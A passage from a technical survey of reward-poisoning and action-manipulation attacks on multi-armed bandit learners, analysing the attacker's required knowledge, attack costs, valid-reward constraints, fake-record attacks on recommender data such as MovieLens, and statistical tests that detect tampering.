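**Medians.** In the first worked example of the epsilon-greedy attack, the learner recorded −0.67, 0.37 and 0.18 from the better arm. Their average is −0.04, below the target's 0, but their median is 0.18. A learner that compared medians would start exploiting the better arm in the next round. Following its rule, the attacker would then set that arm's next two rewards to −0.04, which would lower its median to −0.04 and make the target the higher-ranked arm again.

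The guarantee no longer holds, but the attack in this example is only slightly weaker. A median is robust only while most of the values are genuine, and the attacker alters nearly all the rewards from the better arm. According to *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, replacing the average with a robust statistic means the attacker has to create a larger gap, but it does not fully protect the learner.

**Restarts.** Suppose a UCB learner deletes its data every 10,000 rounds and the attacker doesn't notice. In the running example, the large change in round 3 would normally keep the learner away from the better arm for about 129,000 rounds, but the first restart erases it after 10,000. The attacker still counts the pulls of the target from before the restart, so its margin has shrunk to little more than Δ_0.

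The learner would pull the better arm about 70 times after each restart, or 7,000 times in a million rounds, and the attacker would change its rewards by a total of about 7,500. An attacker who noticed the restarts could start over after each one with a change of 3.45, for a total of about 345. In both cases the total change grows in proportion to T, because the number of restarts does. The attack fails by the definition used here, even though the target gets more than 99% of the pulls.

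Some learners restart only when a statistical test detects a change in the rewards. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* notes that such a test could catch a manipulator who first raises the target's rewards and later lets them fall. The 2018 attacks do not change the target's rewards, but the altered rewards of the other arms vary widely. In the running example, the better arm's first two recorded rewards under UCB are 1 and −2.45.

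A learner that discounts old rewards, giving them less and less weight, behaves much like one that restarts. If the weights add up to about 10,000 rounds of data, and the learner also discounts its pull counts, UCB would return to the better arm about 70 times in every 10,000 rounds. The learner's uncertainty about an arm rises whenever it stops pulling that arm, so no finite margin keeps the learner away from it permanently. Zeng and colleagues suggest discounting the initial data as a defence against fake records, but they have not tested it.

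*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a learner that runs two copies of an algorithm that gradually eliminates inferior arms. Each copy keeps its own averages, and the learner chooses at random which copy to use in each round. If the expected total corruption is C, it uses the slower, more cautious copy with probability 1/C, so that copy is exposed to only a small part of the corruption.

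An attacker who combines all pulls of an arm into one average would misjudge both copies. A large early reduction would affect only the copy then in use, and the other might later receive real rewards that the attacker thought it could leave unchanged. However, the guarantee of Lykouris and colleagues covers only their weaker attacker, who acts before seeing the learner's choice.

EXP3, a randomised algorithm for bandit problems with adversarial rewards, does not base its choices on average rewards. Xu and colleagues say it is robust in their setting, where the attacker must also act before the learner chooses.

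An attacker can avoid most of these problems by subtracting the same amount from every reward of an arm instead of keeping a running total. The arm's average, median and discounted average then all fall by exactly that amount, and so does the average in each copy of a split learner. The constant attack works this way, but it requires an upper bound on the gaps between the arms. Restarts and discounting would still bring the learner back to the other arms at a steady rate.

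### Which knowledge is indispensable

Liu and Shroff are right that each proof covers only one learner, but they overstate what the attacker must know to act. An attacker who sees every pull and reward can use a constant margin against epsilon-greedy, UCB or Thompson sampling without knowing which of them it faces. It also doesn't need to know the exploration schedule, the size of the bonus or the horizon. For Thompson sampling, this rests on a rough calculation, not a published proof.

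The attacker needs a learner that explores less and less over time. If the learner keeps trying every arm at a constant rate, whether through a fixed ε, restarts or discounting, the attacker has to keep altering rewards at a constant rate too. Any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T meets this condition for arms that are clearly worse than the best one, so the attacker can be fairly confident the condition holds without knowing the algorithm.

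To use the 2018 formulas, the attacker must also know which rewards the learner uses and how it turns them into estimates. Not every attack requires this. With rewards between 0 and 1, as in the setting of Rangi and colleagues, an attacker could replace every reward from a non-target arm with 0. It would need no record of earlier rewards, only a target arm whose mean reward is above 0.

More detailed knowledge of the learner mainly lets the attacker succeed with less tampering. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generality and sharpness. In their general attack with fake records, the attacker needs to know only an upper limit on how often the learner will return to an arm that looks inferior, but must add enough records to outweigh all those possible returns. An attacker who knows that the learner runs UCB can push the arm's average low enough to prevent any return before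 the horizon.

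## Attacks that do not need to know the algorithm

The constant attack works on any learner with logarithmic regret, but the attacker must know an upper bound on the reward gaps. Liu and Shroff's adaptive attack by constant estimation (ACE) replaces this bound with an estimate that the attacker updates during the run. Their main theorem is that ACE succeeds against every learner with logarithmic regret.

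### Estimating the gap

The ACE attacker keeps a clean average for each arm. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts

α_t = max{ μ̂_i^0(t) − μ̂_K^0(t) + β(N_i(t)) + β(N_K(t)), 0 }.

The first two terms estimate how much better arm i is than the target. This estimate can be too low because arm i's observed average is below its true mean or because the target's is above its true mean. The two confidence widths allow for both errors. With probability greater than 1 − δ, every reduction is at least as large as the true gap Δ_i and exceeds it by at most 2β(N_i) + 2β(N_K).

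The table below shows ACE applied to the first worked example for epsilon-greedy. In that example, the arms have means 1 and 0, σ is 0.1, δ is 0.025, and the learner pulls the better arm in four rounds.

| Round | ACE's reduction | Reward recorded under ACE | Reward recorded under the 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 50 | 1.34 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
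| 20,000 | 1.21 | −0.21 | 0.08 |

The attack of Jun and colleagues controls the better arm's average. After a large first reduction, it can let positive rewards through, and it subtracts 4.04 in total. ACE subtracts at least the full gap every time, for a total of 5.46, but every reward the learner records from the better arm is then below the target arm's 0, so the better arm looks worse by its median as well as by its average. ACE changes the rewards the learner sees and leaves the learner to interpret them, so the attacker doesn't have to know which statistics the learner keeps or how it uses them.

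This also helps in the earlier example of hidden data, where an epsilon-greedy learner already holds 1,000 genuine rewards from each arm and the 2018 attack can lose the lead repeatedly. With ACE and δ = 0.05, the target takes the lead after about 3,000 altered pulls, which change the rewards by about 4,000 in total. It then keeps the lead because every later reward from the better arm also looks worse than the target's. The attack needs only 3,000 pulls because the attacker has seen just one reward from the target, so it keeps adding the wide β(1) to the amount it subtracts. An attacker with a precise estimate of the target's mean would subtract less each time and need many more pulls.

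### What ACE still assumes

ACE doesn't use the selection rule, the exploration schedule, the size of any bonus or the horizon. It uses the noise level σ, which determines β, and it needs to see every pull and every true reward to keep its clean averages. The attacker must have seen at least one reward from the target arm before it can calculate anything. It must also be able to lower a reward by any amount, since the first reduction in the example turns a reward of 1 into −0.67.

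The learner has to have low regret. Liu and Shroff assume that its regret is of the order of log T with probability at least 1 − δ, on any bandit problem. Their theorem then says that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner pulls the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds and the attack cost is of the order of

Σ_{i<K} (Δ_i + 4β(1)) · log T.

### Does the theorem hold?

The proof first shows that every reduction exceeds the true gap, then cites the proof for the constant attack to conclude that the learner will pull each non-target arm only about log T times. The constant attack gives the learner an ordinary bandit problem with new, fixed means, which the regret guarantee covers. Under ACE, however, the reduction changes from pull to pull and depends on earlier rewards, so the recorded rewards do not come from a fixed distribution, and the guarantee does not cover this case.

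A second, more serious difficulty is that ACE's margin shrinks towards zero as the attacker's estimates improve, so the arms come to look almost equally good. A regret guarantee limits the reward a learner loses, which is the number of times it pulls the worse-looking arm multiplied by the gap between the arms. If the apparent gap is tiny, a learner can pull that arm very often and still have low regret.

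A calculation for UCB shows what happens. Suppose the learner has pulled arm i n times and the target much more often. The attacker has lowered the average of these n rewards by the gap plus the average of β(1), β(2), …, β(n). Because β falls roughly like 1/√n, this average is about 2β(n). For large n, β(n) is close to 2σ√(log n / n), so the margin is about 4σ√(log n / n). The learner returns to the arm when its bonus exceeds the margin, and the two are equal when

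3σ√(log t / n) = 4σ√(log n / n).

This gives 16·log n = 9·log t, or n = t^(9/16). The number of pulls grows a little faster than the square root of t.

The following table shows the running example, in which the arms have means of 1 and 0, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and every reward equals its arm's mean. The 2018 attack uses Δ_0 = σ.

| Rounds | Pulls under ACE | Cost of ACE | Pulls under the 2018 attack | Cost of the 2018 attack |
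|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 | 140 | 2 | 3.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 570 | 600 | 118 | 130 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 143 | 157 |

When the number of rounds grows tenfold, ACE's cost grows by a factor of more than four. The limiting rate of t^(9/16) would give a factor of 3.7, but that approximation becomes accurate only in very long runs. ACE still succeeds against this version of UCB by the definition used here, since its cost and the number of non-target pulls both grow more slowly than T, but the logarithmic bound on its cost does not hold.

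With a larger exploration bonus, ACE can fail altogether. If the bonus is bσ√(log t / N_i), the same calculation gives n = t^(b²/16) for b below 4. For b above 4, the learner pulls the better arm so often that the target's bonus and the β(N_K) terms no longer drop out. In the long run, the learner then pulls arm i

((b − 4)/(b + 4))²

times as often as the target. For Auer and colleagues' original bonus, b is 14.1 when σ is 0.1. With two arms, the better one would keep about 24% of the pulls, and the attack cost would grow in proportion to T. This learner has logarithmic regret on ordinary bandit problems, so the theorem is not true of every such learner.

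These figures leave out the noise in the averages. The noise should not change the growth rates, because in a long run the error in a clean average is much smaller than β.

The attacker can strengthen ACE against these learners by adding a constant Δ_0 to every reward reduction. The apparent gap then never falls below Δ_0, so UCB's pulls of the other arms grow only with log T, as under the 2018 attack. ACE doesn't need this change against epsilon-greedy in a typical run, because a shrinking margin is enough.

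Even with the constant added, the attack is not proven to work against every learner with logarithmic regret, because the reductions still vary with the history and a learner could respond to that drift. For example, the learner in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) computes a confidence interval after each pull, extending β on either side of the arm's average. If the rewards come from one distribution, all of an arm's intervals should contain its true mean. If they have no point in common, the learner concludes that someone has altered the rewards.

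In the running example, this test would catch ACE at the 17th pull of the better arm, around round 4,200. By then the arm's average has risen so far from its very low start that the first and latest intervals don't overlap. The constant attack would not produce this drift, so the test is less likely to catch it.

### The price of ACE in simulations

Liu and Shroff compared ACE with the two 2018 attacks on a two-armed bandit, where one arm had mean reward 0 and the other had a positive mean Δ. The rewards were normally distributed with σ = 0.1, and each of the 100 trials lasted 100,000 rounds. Epsilon-greedy explored with ε_t = 1/t, and the attack on UCB used Δ_0 = σ.

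ACE changed rewards by slightly more in total than the attack built for epsilon-greedy, and by much more than the attack built for UCB. The small difference for epsilon-greedy is consistent with the first table in this section, since both attackers have to cancel the gap on the same few random pulls and ACE adds a little extra each time.

Under UCB, ACE's first reduction is smaller than the specific attack's, and each later reduction does less to keep the learner away than the one before. Ending the trials at 100,000 rounds also favours the specific attack, because in the noise-free example UCB's burst of pulls comes just after that point.

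ACE changed the rewards less in total against Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy than against UCB. Liu and Shroff attribute this to the first two settling on the apparently best arm very quickly, while UCB keeps exploring. In their version of Thompson sampling, an arm's draws have a standard deviation of σ/√N_i. After one altered reward, the better arm's average is about six of these standard deviations below the target's, so the learner is unlikely to pull the better arm a second time.

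They say that the costs are O(log T) and that this confirms the theorem. But over a limited number of rounds, any curve lies below some multiple of log T, so the trials can't distinguish logarithmic growth from the faster growth calculated above.

### Knowing only the regret rate

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) gives a universal attack with a complete proof, but for a different kind of learner, one built for the adversarial setting, where the genuine rewards can follow any sequence fixed in advance. These learners have regret of order T^a, where a is at least 1/2 and less than 1. The attacker knows a, or an upper limit on it, but not the algorithm. It sees each pull and each reward, and must keep every altered reward between 0 and 1.

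Before the run starts, the attacker chooses a rule that sets the reward each arm will appear to give in each round. Ma and Zhou call this rule a template. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulls, so it can't distinguish the attack from an environment whose true rewards follow the template. Its regret guarantee covers any reward sequence fixed in advance. The guarantee therefore also covers the template, even if the template changes from round to round, a step that ACE's proof lacks.

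In the easy case, the target arm's reward is always at least some constant ρ. (Ma and Zhou work with losses, which are turned into rewards here.) The attacker replaces every reward from another arm with 0 and leaves the target's rewards alone. Each pull of another arm then adds at least ρ to the learner's apparent regret. Since that regret totals at most M·T^a for some constant M, the learner can make at most M·T^a/ρ such pulls. Each one adds at most 1 to the attack cost, so the attack cost is also at most M·T^a/ρ.

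If the target sometimes pays nothing, the attacker also has to raise its rewards. In round t, it lifts any target reward below t^(a+γ−1) to that level, where γ is positive and less than 1 − a. This artificial lead shrinks over time, but it is always at least T^(a+γ−1). The regret guarantee therefore allows at most

M·T^a / T^(a+γ−1) = M·T^(1−γ)

pulls of other arms. Raising the target costs up to about T^(a+γ)/(a+γ). A larger γ reduces the first amount and increases the second, and the best balance is γ = (1 − a)/2, which makes the total of the order of T^((1+a)/2). For EXP3, which has a = 1/2, the cost is of the order of √T in the easy case and T^(3/4) in general.

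The lead may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly than the learner's average regret per round, T^(a−1). ACE doesn't meet this condition, because its margins over n pulls add up to only about 4σ√(n·log n). A regret limit of order √T would therefore still allow n to be almost as large as T. ACE's reductions also depend on the learner's past choices, so they are not fixed in advance.

Ma and Zhou tested the easy attack on EXP3 with two arms, a target that always gave a reward of 0.5 and another that always gave 1. In a million rounds, EXP3 chose the target 1.5% of the time without the attack and 98.5% of the time with it, and the attack changed rewards by a total of 14,500. They then set the target's reward to 0 in every round and used the general attack. EXP3 chose the target in 92.4% of a million rounds, and the attack changed rewards by a total of 114,000.

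UCB and epsilon-greedy have no guarantee for arbitrary reward sequences. The easy attack still works on them if the genuine rewards come from fixed distributions and the target's mean is above 0, because the template is then an ordinary bandit problem.

It can require many changes to the rewards, though. On the news site, the attacker would erase all clicks on the two better articles, leaving apparent rates of 0%, 0% and 2%. With σ = 1/2, UCB would still show each of the better articles about 46,500 times in a million visits, so the attacker would have to erase about 4,650 clicks. The 2018 attack needs a total change of about 130, but only because it can record negative clicks.

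Ma and Zhou also prove that an attacker who has to be ready for any learner with regret of the order of T^a can't always keep the total change to the losses below that order. Their example is EXP3 with a learning rate η of the order of T^(−a). If it starts by choosing each of K arms with equal probability, it will keep pulling an arm in a fixed share of the rounds until that arm's recorded losses add up to the order of 1/η, or T^a. If the arm's true loss is always 0, the attacker has to add all of that loss. The upper and lower bounds on the total change match in the easy case, but in the general case a gap remains between T^a and T^((1+a)/2).

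### A budget the size of the regret

In Ma and Zhou's easy case, the attack cost is of the same order as the learner's regret. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found a similar relation in a more complex setting in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. In each round, the learner chooses from a set of options, each described by d features. An option's mean reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner has to learn the weights. As in the attacks above, the attacker sees the choice before changing the reward.

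He et al. prove that if a learner's expected regret on clean data is at most R_T for all weights and options, a total change of order R_T/d is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T on some problem. The best possible R_T is of order d√T, so a budget of order √T is enough to do this to a learner that is nearly optimal on clean data.

Intuitively, a learner with low regret can rarely try options that look bad, so an attacker who falsifies the few rewards that would reveal a good option can keep the learner from finding it. With d directions to explore, at least one gets no more than 1/d of the exploration, which would explain the division by d. A learner that accepts higher regret can get more protection. With R_T = T^0.75 and ten features, the threshold in a million rounds would be on the order of 3,200, compared with 1,000 for the nearly optimal learner. He et al. also give a learner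 that reaches this limit, so the threshold can't be lowered by more than constants and logarithmic factors.

R_T is a worst case over all problems, so the √T doesn't conflict with the logarithmic costs in earlier sections, which apply to one fixed problem as T grows.

He and colleagues' result is weaker than a universal attack in two ways. The attack makes the learner do badly, which is easier than making it choose a particular arm. The result also shows only that a damaging attack exists on some problem, and the changes may be tailored to weights that a real attacker would not know.

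When rewards depend on shared features, an attacker may be unable to steer a learner to a chosen option at low cost. In a plain bandit problem, lowering one arm's rewards does not affect the learner's estimate for the target arm, but when the learner estimates weights common to all options, it also changes the estimates for the others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies this in linear Markov decision processes, where a choice also affects the situation the learner faces next, and gives an optimisation problem whose value shows whether an environment can be attacked. If the value is negative, no attack whose cost grows more slowly than T can make LSVI-UCB, an optimistic learner with low regret, follow the attacker's policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes. Outside the plain bandit problem, low regret alone therefore does not guarantee that a learner can be steered at low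 cost.

### Knowing how often the learner comes back

An attacker may know more than the regret rate without knowing the exact algorithm. Zeng and colleagues, who study fake records added during a run, define a class of "suppression-bounded" learners. A learner belongs to this class if there is a limit B_i on how many more times it will pull arm i while that arm's average stays below another arm's. The limit may depend on the current round, the horizon and the permitted failure probability.

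The attacker uses B_i to decide how many of the lowest possible rewards, r_min, to add to the arm's record. Let N_i be the number of genuine pulls so far, U_i an upper limit on the arm's true mean and L_K a lower limit on the target's mean. The attacker needs more than

[(U_i − L_K)/(L_K − r_min)] · (N_i + B_i)

fake records. The fraction is the number of fake records needed to offset one genuine reward, and the bracket on the right counts the genuine rewards that may have to be offset by the end of the run. The calculation uses nothing else about the learner.

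For epsilon-greedy, B_i is a high-probability limit on the arm's remaining random pulls. A useful limit is harder to get for UCB, because the definition requires only that the arm's average be lower by any amount, and UCB may pull a slightly worse-looking arm almost as often as the best one. Zeng and colleagues get a limit by assuming that the gap stays at least g. UCB then stops pulling the arm once it has about 9σ²·log T/g² recorded rewards. An attacker who relies on this limit must therefore create a definite gap. ACE also lacks such a gap against UCB.

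The same formula shows what the attacker gains from knowing the algorithm. With σ = 1/2, g = 0.2 and a million rounds, the limit is about 777 recorded rewards. If the arm has 300, a UCB learner may pull it up to 477 more times, and an attacker who knows only this number has to prepare for 477 genuine rewards. An attacker who also knows that UCB counts fake records as pulls can add them until the total reaches 777 and the gap is at least 0.2, after which the learner no longer pulls the arm.

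Zeng and colleagues later extended the approach in *Beyond Reward Suppression* to fake records added before the learner starts.

### Learning about the victim during the attack

An attacker can also watch the learner's choices and build a model of it. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents an attack called AdvBandit that does this. It targets learners that use neural networks to predict rewards from a description of each option, called the context. The attacker makes small changes to the contexts before the learner chooses. It sees only the true contexts and the resulting choices, not the rewards, which it leaves unchanged.

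The attack has three main steps:

1. The attacker trains a neural network to reproduce the victim's recent choices, and retrains it at regular intervals because the victim keeps learning.
2. It uses this network to find a small change in the context that would make the victim prefer a bad option.
3. It adjusts three weights according to how well past attacks worked. They determine how much the attack favours success, contexts that look statistically normal, and smooth changes over time.

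The attacker treats the third step as its own bandit problem, in which each arm is a possible setting of the weights. It can alter only a limited number of contexts, so it also chooses the rounds in which an attack looks most worthwhile.

Telikani and Gandomi tested AdvBandit on five learners over 5,000 rounds. On data from the review site Yelp, it succeeded in 78.8% of attempts against NeuralUCB and 76.6% against Neural-LinUCB, both of which use exploration bonuses. The rate was 66.0% against NeuralTS, a form of Thompson sampling, and 58.2% and 53.4% against two learners designed to resist corrupted data. The attacker settled on different weights for different learners. Against NeuralTS, for example, it gave more weight to smooth changes over time.

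AdvBandit assumes something about the algorithm. Its model of the victim adds an uncertainty bonus to each predicted reward and favours the option with the highest sum, as UCB does. The two learners that most resemble this model were also the easiest to attack. The resemblance may have helped, but Thompson sampling's random choices would make it harder to steer even with a perfect model.

The theoretical guarantee assumes one particular victim, R-NeuralUCB, and one of its conditions appears to be reversed. An attacked round counts as favourable if the gap between the best option and the target is larger than the greatest change in predicted rewards that the altered context can cause. Telikani and Gandomi take this to mean that the attacker can close the gap, but a learner with accurate predictions would still choose the best option in such a round. The evidence that AdvBandit can adapt to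 different learners therefore comes only from experiments on these five victims.

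## Limits in working systems: access, valid rewards and timing

An attacker who knows exactly which algorithm a learner runs still has to get false rewards into it. Jun and colleagues' attacks assume that the attacker can rewrite genuine feedback in any round, using values of any size. Attacking UCB takes little manipulation mainly because of the last assumption, since one very low reward early on produces most of the effect. Jun and colleagues say in their conclusion that applications with bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis.

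### Clicks and star ratings

Suppose the news site has shown each of its three articles once and nobody has clicked. The learner then shows one of the better articles a second time, again without a click. With σ = Δ_0 = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the 2018 attack on UCB requires a margin of 3.75, so the attacker must record this showing as −7.5 clicks. A system that stores clicks as 0 or 1 can't hold that value, and one that can store any number could reject it with a range check.

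Star ratings have the same problem. For ratings from 1 to 5, σ = 2 is large enough. If there are three products, and the target's first rating is 3 stars and a rival's is 5, the attack records the rival's second rating as about −29 stars. With σ = 1, it would still be −14.

The lowest valid rating can't replace this value. If the target averages 3 stars and the rival has only one-star ratings, the target leads by 2 stars, but UCB's bonus for a product with a single rating is larger than that lead from the start. It takes about 124 one-star ratings to keep UCB from choosing the rival again before round one million. Each rating is valid, but 124 in a row would look odd for a product that buyers like.

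Restricting the attacker to valid rewards increases the total change much less for epsilon-greedy than for UCB, because the attacker has to alter rewards from epsilon-greedy's random pulls anyway. On the news site, the attacker can record every click on the two better articles as 0. Their averages are then 0, so the target stays ahead in exploitation rounds once it has received a single click. With the schedule of Auer and colleagues, the attacker would erase about 5,350 clicks in a million visits, about a third more than the total change of about 4,100 under the 2018 attack. For UCB, as calculated earlier, the total rises about 36-fold, from about 130 to about 4,650.

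Some rewards have no such limits. For example, revenue per visit can be negative when customers return goods, so a large negative entry might pass as genuine.

### Rewriting feedback or adding to it

An attacker who rewrites rewards needs access to the system's internal data stream. Under UCB, the attacker would change few rewards but would have to watch every round, because the timing of those changes depends on when the learner tries a better arm. If the attacker misses a round, it can make up for the omission at the next pull, as long as it knows what reward the learner recorded.

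Zeng and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an outsider to overwrite real users' rewards. In their example of a restaurant app, an attacker can't keep changing the ratings of thousands of real customers, but can register fake accounts and submit false reviews. This attacker has less control over real ratings but more choice of targets, since a fake user can rate any restaurant, not just the one the app has recommended.

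In Zeng and colleagues' model, the attacker adds records, each consisting of an arm and a reward within the valid range, and the learner processes them like any others. A fake record changes the arm's average, adds one to its pull count and advances the round counter. They measure an attack by the number of fake records and by how far the fake rewards differ from the arms' true means. For an attack to succeed, both must grow more slowly than T. Only genuine pulls of the target arm count towards success.

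### The simultaneous attack on UCB

Their basic attack adds one batch of fake records to each non-target arm. The attacker first chooses a constant δ_0, which sets the size of the margin, and waits until the arm has log T/δ_0² records, rounded up. It then calculates the level to which the arm's average must fall,

L = μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − 3σδ_0,

and adds

[(μ̂_i − L)/(L − r_min)] · log T/δ_0²

records with the lowest valid reward, r_min. The fraction is the number of fake records needed to offset each existing one.

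The waiting time follows from the lemma used earlier for Zuo's attack. Under that lemma, an arm with N records and an average at or below L is not pulled until round exp(N·δ_0²). When N is log T/δ_0², that round is T, so one batch per arm is enough for the whole run. A larger δ_0 lets the attacker act sooner but requires a lower average.

The formula works only if L is above r_min. To guarantee this in advance, Zeng and colleagues assume that

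r_min ≤ μ_K − 3β(1) − 3σδ_0.

Clicks can't satisfy this condition. With ten arms, σ = 1/2, δ = 0.05 and δ_0 = 0.2, the lowest valid reward would have to be below −4.7 even if the target were clicked every time. Zeng and colleagues point out that in practice r_min has to be below L only at the moment of the attack, when the learner has many records of the target and β is much smaller.

Even the weaker condition rules out many targets. With the same settings and a million rounds, the attacker waits for 346 records. If the target also has 346 records by then, 2β is 0.32 and 3σδ_0 is 0.3, so L is above zero only if more than about 62% of the target's ratings are positive. The table shows the batch size for a rival film with 90% positive ratings.

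| Target's positive ratings | Level L for the rival's average | Fake ratings per rival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.18 | 1,400 |
| 70% | 0.08 | 3,800 |
| 65% | 0.03 | 11,700 |
| 60% | below 0 | impossible |

A smaller δ_0 lowers the threshold but makes the attacker wait longer, and it wouldn't help on the news site. Without an attack, UCB would show the 2% article only about 15,000 times in a million visits, and 2β would still be about 0.057, so the attacker could never be confident that an average of 0 for the other articles was low enough.

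### The MovieLens test

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on data from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They sampled ten films, converted the ratings to 0 or 1, and drew each simulated reward at random according to the film's average. The target was the least popular film. They ran UCB 20 times at each of several horizons up to a million rounds, with the same settings as above.

In one million rounds, UCB chose the target film 99.68% of the time. Almost all of the remaining 0.32% came from the waiting period, when it pulled each of the nine other films 346 times, for a total of 0.31% of rounds. After the first fake records for a film arrived, UCB never pulled that film again.

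For comparison, the researchers added the same fake records for each film at random times, and the learner then chose the target only 0.02% of the time. This is probably because a few thousand zeros can outweigh 346 genuine ratings, but not the hundreds of thousands that a popular film has collected if the attacker acts late. The attacker therefore needs to know T and see the rating count and average for every film, including the target. It can get much of this information from a site that publishes average ratings and review counts, but click counts are usually private.

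A large batch of bad reviews might alert the site, so Zeng and colleagues also studied an attacker who can add only a few records at a time and must wait between batches. With at most ten records per batch, the learner still chose the target 99.68% of the time. The upper bound on the total number of fake records is the same as for a single batch.

Their test on Thompson sampling provides less evidence about attacks limited to valid rewards. The learner chose the target arm 99.99% of the time after an average of 17.65 fake records, about two per non-target arm. But the genuine rewards had means between 0.45 and 0.9, and by the attack's formula, two fake records can lower an arm's average far enough only if each has a reward of about −18 or less.

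### Poisoning the learner's starting history

An attacker may have access only before the system goes live. Zeng and colleagues study this case in *Beyond Reward Suppression*. The attacker plants fake records in the starting log, and these must keep influencing the learner for up to T rounds as genuine rewards dilute them.

The attacker must decide how to divide the fake records between high rewards for the target arm and low rewards for its rivals. Suppose the target's true mean is close to the minimum valid reward, and the attacker wants to keep the target's average at least ρ above that minimum through round T. If valid rewards span a range of width R, this takes about ρT/R fake records, each with the maximum reward.

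A rival's average can't fall below the minimum either. Even if all its records are as low as possible, it still has its bonus, 3σ√(log T / N_i). The bonus stays below ρ only if the rival has more than 9σ²·log T/ρ² records. The total number of fake records is therefore about

ρT/R + 9σ²(K−1)·log T/ρ².

Without promotion, ρ is close to zero and the second term becomes enormous. If the target never pays anything, each rival would need about as many records as the target collects in the entire run. The total is smallest when

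ρ = (18Rσ²(K−1)·log T / T)^(1/3),

which yields the growth rate of T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) and the two-thirds share for the target given earlier.

To prove the lower bound, Zeng and colleagues apply the same comparison to the last round, when a fully successful attack must still make UCB choose the target. Under any attack, the rivals' average rewards are no lower than the minimum reward, and genuine rewards make up nearly all of the target's record. The attacker can therefore satisfy the comparison only by adding favorable rewards for the target or more reward records for the rivals. Every attack that makes UCB choose the target in every round faces this trade-off.

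With ten arms, clicks as rewards and a million rounds, the formula gives ρ = 0.08 and about 124,000 fake records, or about one record in eight. Of these, 82,000 favor the target. At a billion rounds, the total is about 14 million, or 1.4% of all records. The number of fake records grows more slowly than T, but in a run of ordinary length the attacker would still need a very large number of fake users.

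The attack needs far fewer fake records when the target has a higher mean reward. If the attacker were sure that the target's mean was at least 0.5, it would not need to promote the target, and about 1,100 fake records would be enough. On the news site, an attacker who knew the target's true click rate of 2% would need about 155,000 fake showings without clicks if it only added them to the other two articles. Adding about 30,000 fake clicks for the target would reduce the total to about 55,000 fake records.

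The researchers also tested this attack on MovieLens data. They counted ratings of at least four stars as 1 and the rest as 0, and chose the film *Glitter* as the target because it had the lowest average above zero, with 11 of its 669 ratings counted as 1. The other options were the most-rated films. After the attack, UCB chose *Glitter* in every live round of every trial.

They compared this with an attacker who intervenes during the run whenever UCB pulls a film other than *Glitter*, but must keep rewards within the valid range. After a million rounds, the learner still chose other films nearly half the time. The index formula gives the same result. If the nine rivals have averages of 0 and *Glitter* has 0.016, UCB needs more than 50,000 pulls of each rival to tell them apart from *Glitter*. An attacker with access to every round can therefore do worse than one who acts only once but is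 free to promote the target.

The attacker who acts only once must know T, the learner's policy and the genuine log. Zeng and colleagues also assume that the genuine log is short and that the learner trusts all of it.

### Changing the action instead of the reward

Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, describe an attacker who changes which arm the system actually pulls, without altering the rewards. On the news site, the learner might choose one article while the attacker shows the reader another. The learner then records the reader's response as the reward for the article it chose. Every reward is genuine, so a range check would not detect the attack.

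The attack works by making every non-target arm look like the worst one. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm, the attacker replaces it with the arm that has the smallest value of

μ̂_i^0 − β(N_i^0),

where both quantities refer to the arms really pulled. This is UCB's principle in reverse. The attacker keeps trying arms that could plausibly be the worst, and soon settles on the one that is. The learner's averages for all non-target arms then move towards the worst arm's mean.

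If the target isn't the worst arm, the number of swaps against UCB grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Liu and Lai tested the attack on ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1, a target mean of 0.2 and σ = 0.1. The learner pulled the target in nearly all of the ten million rounds. By their theorem, the attack makes at most about 27,000 swaps in this case.

The attack doesn't work if the target is the worst arm, as on the news site, because the attacker has nothing worse to show. Liu and Lai prove that with a budget of order log T, no attacker can keep UCB's pulls of the other arms below the order of T^α, for any α less than 9/(64K). This limit is weak, because with ten arms T^α is still below 2 after ten million rounds, and the theorem does not rule out success with a larger budget. An attacker could also replace some pulls of the target with a better arm, which would make the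 target look better to the learner. By the same calculation as for the poisoned log, the number of swaps would grow roughly like T^(2/3).

Liu and Lai consider their attack harder to carry out than changing rewards, because the attacker can't choose the reward the learner will see.

### Attacking without watching

The observation-free attack of Xu and colleagues also keeps rewards between 0 and 1, and it ends after the opening rounds.

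In the first phase of the attack, the attacker sets all rewards to 0. If the attacker made only the non-target arms look bad from the start, the learner would soon stop pulling them, leaving few chances to add low rewards to their records. The 2018 attacks don't have this problem. When all arms look equally bad, the learner keeps trying each of them and collects many zeros for each. These zeros later outweigh the genuine rewards from occasional pulls.

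Xu and colleagues count every round in which the attacker changes any arm's reward, even if the learner doesn't pull that arm. Against UCB, this count is on the order of K·log T/μ², where μ is the target's mean. The target in their test had a mean of 0.8, which made the attack short. For the 2% article on the news site, K·log T/μ² is already about 104,000 in a million visits.

The attacker doesn't need to see the learner's choices, but it needs complete control over the feedback in the opening rounds. It has to know both T and the algorithm to set the number of those rounds. It can estimate the target's mean reward from the genuine rewards in the first phase.

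### What a statistical test would notice

A range check finds impossible values, while the test by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, checks whether an arm's rewards seem to come from one distribution. It raises an alarm when the confidence intervals around the arm's successive averages have no point in common. If the rewards are genuine and come from fixed distributions, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

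The next table applies the test to the examples in this and earlier sections. The figures are calculated with δ = 0.05 in the test and assume that every genuine reward equals its arm's mean. The calculation for the poisoned log also assumes ten arms, a target arm with a mean reward of 0.016 and a learner that also tests its starting records.

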